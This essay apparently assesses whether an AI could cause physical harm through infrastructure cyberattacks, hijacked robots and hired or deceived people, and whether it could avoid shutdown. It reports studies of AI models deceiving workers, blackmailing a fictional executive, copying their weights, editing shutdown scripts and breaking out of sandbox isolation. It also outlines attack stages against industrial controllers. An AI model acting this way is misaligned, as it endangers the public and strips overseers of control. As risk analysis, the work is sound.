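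On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers hit energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. At more than 30 wind and solar farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that let grid operators control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also got into a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Security software there blocked their data-destroying program, and the heating stayed on.

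The attack did more harm at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. While the attackers were still in the network, staff began repairs at about 7:30 in the morning, at first thinking a contractor had made a mistake. They reset the controllers, reloaded the programs from backups and had the plant working again after a short outage. No one's heat or electricity was interrupted. One controller, which the attackers had used as a way in and then sabotaged, never started again.

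Accounts differ on how close Poland came to something worse. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska accepts that the attackers had enough access to the wind and solar farms to risk interrupting their output, but it found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. The minister's remark fits the large heating plant better, since one piece of security software stopped that attack. The attackers were skilled and patient. In July 2026, officials formally blamed Russia's Federal Security Service for the attacks already made public, though CERT Polska didn't name a culprit for the attack on the smaller plant.

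In both countries, people could restore service quickly because the heavy machinery was intact. But in an attack on an Israeli food producer, the intruder used the plant's own controls to destroy a refrigeration system's compressors, according to a review of incidents in the second quarter of 2026 cited by Help Net Security. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, and had to rework all of it because the new compressors didn't match the old ones.

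Another program from the same review, ZionSiphon, was meant to sabotage Israeli water plants. A mistake in its code made it delete itself, and its developers had never finished the part that would have altered the water. Only a handful of the roughly forty incidents in the review reached machinery. So far, few of the many people who want to wreck a plant have known how to do it.

### Why a broken transformer is worse than a blackout

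Grid operators can restart a grid that hackers have switched off without breaking anything, and they train to do so. Replacing a large transformer that hackers have destroyed can take much longer. These machines can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers make most of them to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025.

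If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers in the 2015 attack had lost power for the full six hours, the outage would have totaled 1.35 million customer-hours. A broken transformer that left 20,000 customers without power for a year would cause 175 million, about 130 times as many. Engineers would usually reroute power or install a spare long before then. But a country keeps a limited number of spares, and an attack that broke dozens of transformers at once could use them up.

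Hackers can, in principle, destroy large electrical machines. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that connected it to the grid. Hackers are not publicly known to have done the same to a large transformer in service. Russia has had skilled hackers and strong reason to use them against Ukraine, yet since October 2022 most of the lasting damage to Ukraine's grid has come from missiles and drones. This suggests that breaking heavy equipment through a network is hard, or at least less reliable than attacking it with explosives.

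An AI without missiles would have to use the harder method of attacking machines through the networks they are connected to. Its success would depend on how well it could break into those networks and whether it could work out what would wreck the machines there.

### What AI systems can do on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on imitation computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,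 Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. It matters more that two models could complete the whole task, when none could before April.

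Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but The Decoder notes that they got stuck on the office computers before reaching the control system. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of whether they could handle industrial equipment. The newer Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

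These test networks are easier to attack than real ones. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The networks also lack some common defensive software. In Poland, security software protected the large heating plant, and alert staff kept the outage at the smaller one short. A test without either defense can't show whether an AI would have got past them.

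Other evidence suggests that defences still matter a great deal. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests, AI agents sometimes got past defences on individual computers, but they left warning signs and their results varied a lot from run to run.

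OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is a much stronger attacker. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as OpenAI's previous model. Irregular considered Astra a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Hardened systems can also become vulnerable when a model discovers new flaws, and in OpenAI's own tests Astra found and used two that nobody had known about.

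Many industrial sites aren't well secured. CERT Polska found basic security lapses at the Polish sites, and a small water company may have nobody watching its network at night, so even an attacker who is easy to detect can do harm there.

In 2026, AI models also broke into real organisations without anyone intending it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face the same summer. These cases show that AI agents can break into real computer systems as well as simulated ones. They are weaker evidence about physical damage, because getting into an organisation's computers is only the first step in damaging a machine.

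The ability is also spreading. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published tests of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *Sovereign by necessity* concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network without human help. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

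### From the network to the machine

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents could do after a break-in. They wired four commercial industrial controllers to simulations of simple processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping a tank at the right level. They gave the agents a network connection to a controller and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds. The agents knew roughly what the process was, but not how the controller was programmed or which of its settings did what.

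The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192.

Most failures came at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never read any data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant setting but couldn't keep the process in the harmful state, often because the controller's own logic counteracted the change. When Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the runs with more detailed readings from the process, the share of agents that reached their goal after changing a relevant setting rose from 44% to 64%.

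This weakens the idea that a lack of engineering knowledge will keep AI systems out, because the agents worked out part of what they needed by trial and error. But a simulated tank resets after every run, unlike a real one. An agent that trips a real safety device on its first try alerts the staff and may not get another chance. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether an agent could damage equipment, affect a whole plant or cope with operators who fought back. Their agents also started with access to controllers that the researchers had deliberately left open to changes.

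*PLCBench* tested simple processes, and a power station is far more complicated. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and critical infrastructure, found that some AI-assisted techniques may carry over from office networks to industrial ones. Using them well still requires understanding the process and the particular site.

People have already tried to get that understanding from AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government bodies. One was the water utility in Monterrey. Help Net Security reports that the intruder was only looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to industrial equipment. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos, which investigated, found no sign that the intruder saw anything behind it.

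Attackers are also using AI to prepare. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the American agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, concerns a campaign against one widely used family of controllers. The attackers disguised AI-written programs as legitimate monitoring tools and used them to explore American installations, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice for water companies. In both Monterrey and this campaign, people used AI as a tool, whereas an AI working alone would need to make the same judgements without them.

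### Hijacked robots and vehicles

Unlike fixed factory controllers, cars, drones and mobile robots can travel to a target. In the RAND report *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a hostile future AI, able to do any intellectual task a person can, could take control of millions of robots through a single software update. An AI that started with only a network connection would gain physical capability by hijacking such a fleet, without building anything.

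The worst example Vermeer and colleagues give is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked machines carry explosives to the area's fuel tanks, while driverless vehicles block the roads and keep emergency services out. The attack puts about a million people at risk and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. They point out that recovery might also be slow if robots had taken over repair work by then, because there might not be enough trained people left to do it.

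Some evidence supports the idea that one flaw could affect a whole fleet. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the problem. Driverless cars can also cause trouble just by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stalled at junctions and the company suspended its service, though no hacker was involved.

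The port attack needs much more than that, because somebody has to obtain and load the explosives, which no software update can do. Robots would need good hands as well as mobility to do the loading, and most of the machines in use today are cars, drones and simple household or factory robots. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that existing security practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly, and that robots will probably do more good than harm in most settings. They also recommend building robots for specific jobs, since a hijacked lawnmower can do less than a hijacked humanoid.

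An attacker may be able to hijack a robot without breaking into its software. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests on robots that plan their actions with the same kind of AI that chatbots use. The robots refused direct orders to hurt someone, but many of their safeguards failed when the researchers presented the request as dialogue for a film. In one test, a robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

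The tests show that a robot's AI can't be trusted to refuse harmful instructions. They don't show that a stranger could send those instructions from another country, because the researchers already had a way to instruct the robots. Barez wants a physical emergency brake that works whatever the AI does, like a relief valve in a chemical plant.

Even a successful hijacking would probably be brief. Vehicles crash or run out of charge, and owners can disconnect the rest once they realise what is happening. A fleet of hijacked cars could kill many people within hours, but it would be poorly suited to keeping a country's power off for a year, unless the cars destroyed something that took a year to replace.

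### Cyber weapons that states might build

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think researchers have worried too much about killer robots, roughly because a robot weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither and can copy itself. They argue that states will therefore build AI agents to attack electricity, fuel and water systems, and that such an agent could cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it.

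In their argument, a government would give the AI hostile goals, so the AI wouldn't need to develop them itself. States already threaten each other's infrastructure to gain leverage. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government, as a cheaper substitute for nuclear weapons. Competition could push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

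Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages and find that AI tools can already do, or nearly do, the first six. In the last stage, the attacker carries out the mission, and this is where any physical damage would happen. They call this stage the weakest link and say that reliable software to coordinate it is only a technical possibility. Their worked example ends with an agent deleting a country's voter records, which would be serious but wouldn't physically damage any machines.

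Part of that gap has closed since they wrote. AI agents have completed AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and *PLCBench* shows that some can use access to a controller to cause a harmful physical state, at least in a laboratory. A government could also give its AI agent resources that an AI acting alone would lack, such as stolen plans of a power station or access that its spies had secured years earlier.

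Losing control of malware also has a precedent. NotPetya, which did not use AI, spread back into Russia, the country accused of releasing it, and hit the oil producer Rosneft among others.

The argument is weaker on the scale of the damage. An agent that failed at nine sites in ten could still succeed at 20 out of 200, and it could easily run more copies of itself. But defenders would learn from the first failures, and most large plants differ enough that a method for wrecking one won't necessarily work on another. The attack in Poland, which was at least partly automated, could hit 30 wind and solar farms in a day partly because the farms used similar equipment. Each farm was also small enough that the grid could do without it. An agent could do far more lasting harm if it found the same weakness in equipment that was large, widely used and slow to replace. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping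 backups that don't depend on computers, and these would help most with that kind of equipment.

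## Could an AI use people as its hands?

When no connected machine can do a job, an AI could try to get a person to do it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. In the early cases in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, such as the Halloween parade, people did small things willingly or by mistake. It is much less clear how much strangers would do for an AI, how well they would do it and how long they would continue.

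### Paying for errands

To hire someone, an AI needs money, a way to send it and somewhere to find workers, and it can arrange all of these online. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes through people it hires on freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork.

Since February 2026, AI agents have also been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a site made for them. An agent can search for people by location and skill, send them instructions and pay them, often in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that early jobs included collecting a parcel from a post office and, for $100, holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The article describes the site as probably a gimmick.

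The most careful study of the site is Mehta and Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). They downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them directly, without going through the web page. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another offered a job handing a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. The median pay was $25. They point out that a person could have been behind any of these posts, so we can't tell from the 99 listings how many AIs decided to hire someone.

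Their study is better evidence that people will apply for such jobs than that they will do them. The typical listing drew 29 applications. One that sought help with the one-time codes that protect online accounts drew 79, and one offering $150 for each verified account at a financial company drew 35. So some people will apply for a job that looks suspicious, although they may not all have understood what they were applying for. But the posters had filled almost none of the openings, and only 14 listings required anyone to be in a particular location.

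*Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, published by The Decoder, reports that Reece Rogers of WIRED earned nothing in two days on the site. He offered himself for $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. When he applied for jobs, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours because he hesitated. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), the German newspaper Die Zeit reported that a researcher who downloaded the site's data found no completed bookings, and that more than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. This account is second-hand and may be inaccurate, and Artificial Studio sells AI tools.

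RentAHuman seems to have been short of employers. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that more than 160,000 people had signed up and 81 agents were posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported that the site was claiming 776,000 sign-ups by July, and the site has since raised that figure to 787,000. Neither of these later figures measures completed jobs. The shortage of employers could end quickly if more agents had money to spend.

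Legal identity is a bigger obstacle for an AI than finding workers. JURIST notes that no legal system recognises an AI as a person, so an AI presumably couldn't open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. It would need cryptocurrency, a stolen identity or a human to act as its front. It could more easily pass as human to the workers. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 job posters as human, including everyone who posted through software, so applicants had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them.

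A platform could also block the crudest jobs with little effort. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that check for signs such as a request to create accounts in bulk or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of them abusive. This somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because Mehta and Deshkumar tested them on the same listings they had studied to write them. A careful AI would also word its jobs to avoid such signs.

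Some people will accept much worse jobs than these from a stranger. In March 2024, a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Russia's Wagner Group had recruited their organiser over Telegram, a messaging app. An AI could presumably send the same messages. The police traced the men within weeks, and several went to prison. Anyone who hires saboteurs this way can probably use each one only once, and leaves the police a trail of phones and payments.

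### Managing the people it hires

Besides hiring people, an employer has to notice when the work goes wrong. In 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, stocked the shelves at Claude's request. Claude found suppliers for some unusual requests, but it sold goods below cost, gave discounts to people who asked nicely, and lost money. It also claimed to have discussed restocking with an employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to find another restocking service.

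Anthropic reported at the end of that year that newer models and better tools had mostly ended the losses, although staff could still talk the shopkeeper into bad deals. On its page at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs it, RentAHuman says it is running its own live trials, including a laundromat managed by an AI, but it gives no results.

Both settings are easy in one respect, because the helpers know an AI is in charge and want the experiment to work. An AI with something to hide would have to manage people who might cheat it, and it would see their work only through the photographs they chose to send. For example, someone could collect $25 for photographing a locked door without going there.

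### Persuading people to help

Persuading people costs less than paying them, but it requires their attention and some of their trust. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with an AI or a human trying to change their mind. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and had paid time to prepare.

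The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. Even after the coaching, the AI moved people's views about four points further than they did.

The advantage came mainly from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI directing someone through an earpiece would face a similar limit, because people can only listen so fast. Still, an AI only as persuasive as a champion debater could hold thousands of conversations at once.

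The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by about 21p. That threefold advantage over professionals is striking, but participants were giving pennies they had just received to a famous charity, with little effort. This is very weak evidence about whether they would give up an evening a week for an AI, let alone break the law for it.

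The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. An AI that needed a volunteer for a year would therefore have to keep talking to them. It could do that easily, and a long relationship might work much better than one chat with a stranger. The users who demanded GPT-4o back had formed an attachment to it over months. The experiments didn't test long relationships, and they also paid participants to sit through a conversation that most people would be free to leave.

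### Deceiving them

An AI that lies to its helpers needs a false identity and a story that passes whatever checks they make. People seem bad at checking what they read in a chat. In the persuasion experiments, people were about as likely to feel lied to whether few or many of a persuader's claims were false.

In 2023, testers working with OpenAI had GPT-4 ask a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had to operate the web browser for GPT-4, so the case shows more about its ability to lie than its ability to act alone. Human criminals have since gone much further with AI tools. In early 2024, fraudsters used fake video of an employee's colleagues to get about $25 million out of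 the engineering firm Arup, a deception that only had to last until the money was transferred.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a real person without anyone telling it to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security test in which the agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it can't yet tell how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being alert.

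The maintainer was hard to fool because maintainers check other people's code as part of their job. A courier with a sealed box is much easier to fool, since couriers don't expect to know what they are carrying. A plan is much more likely to fail if it has to fool an inspector, a bank's fraud team or a suspicious landlord every month for several years.

### Threatening them

Coercion requires leverage, such as a secret the victim wants to keep or a believable threat of harm. An AI that has broken into someone's email might find such a secret. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave AI models from several developers access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. Because the executive was fictional, the experiment shows that models can devise blackmail, but not whether a real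 victim would give in.

Victims of online blackmail often give in, but human blackmailers mostly ask for money, which a frightened person can send in five minutes. Physical work takes longer, and in that time the victim can call the police, confess to whoever the secret would hurt, or deliberately do the job badly. If the AI publishes the secret, it has nothing left to threaten with. It also can't easily watch a victim who leaves their phone at home.

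Blackmail therefore makes most sense against one person with unusual access, such as a guard with the keys to a control room, for one short task. It makes little sense as a way to staff a factory, because an AI would need separate leverage over every worker, and victims who discovered each other would have reason to act together against it. An AI that already controlled people's wages or electricity could threaten many of them at once, but it would then already have most of the power it was trying to get.

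### Can novices do skilled work on instruction?

A willing helper may still lack the skill to do the work. This matters a great deal for the scenario in which a superintelligent AI needs only a couple of assistants and a laboratory, and for any plan that relies on coaching unskilled people through technical work by phone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of something close to this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had no teaching apart from safety training and a lesson in using AI, but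 could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

With only nine successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it 2.6 times. Forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, and the trial was too small for the much lower rates that occurred. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

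Other measures favored the AI group. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for those models and users.

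Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description. Over the weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the group without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial could easily understate what an AI could achieve by directing people. Models have improved a lot since the summer of 2025. Those in the trial responded only when asked, and 40% of the people who had them never gave them a picture. An AI that watched through a camera and interrupted at the first mistake might do much better. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment, materials and wages, and nobody had to keep the work secret. They warn that their results don't show that novices could set up a working laboratory or complete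 a whole project.

An AI could avoid the problem by hiring people who already have the skill, but a trained engineer is far more likely than a novice to realise what the work is for. Few people will understand the job well enough to do it without also understanding enough to object, unless it has an innocent explanation that satisfies experts too.

### One errand or a workforce

Getting someone to run a single errand therefore looks fairly easy. The job is short and ordinary, a photograph may be enough to check it, and if the first person doesn't do it, the AI can hire another. Sustained skilled work by thousands of people is much harder to arrange, even for an AI that is very good at finding and persuading each of them.

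The risk of exposure grows with the number of helpers. Suppose that each helper has a 1% chance per year of going to the police. The chance that none of them does so in the first year is 97% with three helpers, 37% with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. The 1% is made up, and the calculation assumes that each helper decides alone, whereas in practice workers talk to each other. Someone who gets odd instructions may think little of them until a colleague mentions getting some too, and then the whole group may start asking questions. Governments have kept secrets among thousands of people, as in the Manhattan Project, but they had guards, courts and a cause that their workers believed in.

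Mistakes add up in a similar way. If a project has a hundred steps and each worker gets theirs right 95% of the time, everything goes right in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Companies deal with this by having supervisors inspect the work and send people back to fix it. An AI could hire supervisors too, but they would see more of the project than the other workers, so they would be the most likely to work out what it was.

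The best answer to these objections is that an AI could work through a lawful business. If it controlled an ordinary haulage or construction company, it could employ thousands of people on legal work, and they could talk freely because they would have nothing to report. Only the company's real owner would be a secret, and many employees already couldn't say who really owns their company. The AI would still need human directors to sign documents and deal with banks and tax inspectors. This would give it a lot of physical capability, but only while it behaved like a business.

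Some plans need only one person. The control computers at Natanz had no connection to the internet, and most accounts hold that somebody carried Stuxnet inside on a USB drive. If an AI can get one person to do something like that, it could reach machines that a network attack couldn't, and the damage could last much longer than the task itself. Keeping a power station running, by contrast, takes a trained crew on every shift, day after day.

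## Could an AI keep itself from being switched off?

The people who keep an AI's hardware running can turn it off, but the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere. Whether this would keep it running depends on how soon people realised they had to act and how many places the AI had reached by then.

### Five ways to stop an AI

Somebody who wants to stop an AI can end the program, close the account it runs under, delete its weights, disconnect it from the network, or cut the building's power. Different people control each of these.

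| Action | Who can do it | How fast | What resisting it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the program | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | Seconds | Digital: blocking the command or restarting afterwards |
| Closing the account | The cloud company, AI developer or bank that provides it | Minutes, once somebody decides to | Digital: opening another account under another name |
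| Deleting the weights | Whoever holds each copy | Minutes per copy | Digital: making copies elsewhere first |
| Disconnecting the network | Staff on the site, or its internet provider | Minutes for one building | Digital beforehand, physical afterwards |
| Cutting the power | The site's operator, the electricity company or the police | Minutes to hours | Physical: keeping people away from the equipment |

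People end programs, close accounts and delete files through computers, so software can block these actions. An AI with enough access to its own server could disable the command that stops it. It could do much less about a circuit breaker that a worker opens by hand. Stopping the worker would take a robot, a guard, or somebody else willing to interfere. Cutting the power can be slow, but only because somebody also has to shut down the backup batteries and diesel generators.

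Cutting the power leaves the weights on the disks, so anyone who turns the machines back on can restart the AI. Disconnecting an AI from the network leaves it running but unable to reach anything outside the building. Only deleting every copy ends a model for good, and people can't do that with an open-weight model.

People also have to find the AI before they can stop it. Developers run a single model in several data centres at once, but one company controls all those servers and can stop the programs on them remotely. A copy on a rented or stolen server is much harder to stop, because the developer may not know the copy exists and the server's owner may not know what the server is running.

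### What a copy needs

A language model can't normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, but an agent with access to the computer that stores them could copy them. A company's security therefore largely determines whether its best model can get out. Once out, the copy needs suitable chips, which it must either pay to rent or use without the owner noticing, and a way to stay on the machine.

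AISI, the British institute that ran the simulated network attacks, has tested parts of this process. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tasks, including passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

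According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. This weakness is important because a copy that can't stay on its server gives little protection against shutdown.

AISI warned that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate itself in practice. It judged that the models would probably fail in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An AI with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

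Newer tests cover the whole sequence. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

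Those models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Several Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful, which runs on a single data-centre chip, managed it in 16 of 48 attempts. In one demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

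Copying an open-weight model preserves a running agent with a particular goal. The model itself was already safe from deletion, because nobody could delete every copy. Air and colleagues didn't test the harder case, in which a leading company's model copies its own weights out of the company's systems and finds enough hardware to run on.

Money would be only a minor obstacle for a small model. Renting the chip it runs on costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. An AI that could do paid work online might well earn that, and a copy on a stolen server would have no rent to pay.

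Copies could also spread faster than people found them. Each replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, as a larger Qwen model did against the third machine in a chain. It would make about 14 new copies in ten days, and each of those could do the same.

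But that calculation assumes an endless supply of servers to attack. The test servers each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and the researchers told the agents which server to attack. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding ones that an agent could reach and break into. Such servers are also expensive, so their owners have a reason to watch for unauthorized use. Moving more than a hundred gigabytes of weights leaves traces too, although AI companies routinely move files that large.

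A hidden copy would also risk exposing itself by causing disruption. An attack on a country's ports, for example, would draw investigators towards its servers. It might survive for a long time if it did nothing that anyone could trace, but then it wouldn't be disrupting much.

### Would an AI resist?

AISI has seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously in its tests, but other researchers have provoked attempts. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, and it then copied its own weights out in 35 to 80% of trials. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. In another experiment, researchers gave models control of a group of servers and put them under pressure to keep a service running, and more than half of the models tried to replicate.

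An agent might make itself harder to switch off without caring about its own survival. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent manages a service while an automated process periodically shuts down part of it. An agent that was only trying to do its job well might make extra copies, because they would keep the service available.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. A model answered a series of questions, using a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction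 to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were confusing because they required a model both to finish the questions and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. When they added that accepting the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then ran tests with its own clearer instructions and reported that a few models, including xAI's Grok 4, still resisted in some runs.

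*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions what the experiment implies about future systems, because a model avoiding shutdown to answer a few more questions is weak evidence of whether a later model would resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

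Confusion explains most of these results better than a drive to survive does, because one clarifying sentence removes most of the resistance. But an agent that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task might get round it as effectively as one that wanted to live, and operators won't always write perfect instructions. The models in the experiment, however, could change the script that was about to stop them, which an operator can prevent by ending the program from a separate machine that the agent can't reach.

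Palisade has also tried a version in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot, the model interfered with the software behind the robot's shutdown button to finish the patrol. A switch wired directly to the battery, like the emergency brake Barez wants, would have had no software for the model to interfere with.

### How long it took to notice the Hugging Face attack

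The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long people can take to realise they need to stop something. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got round the controls isolating them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

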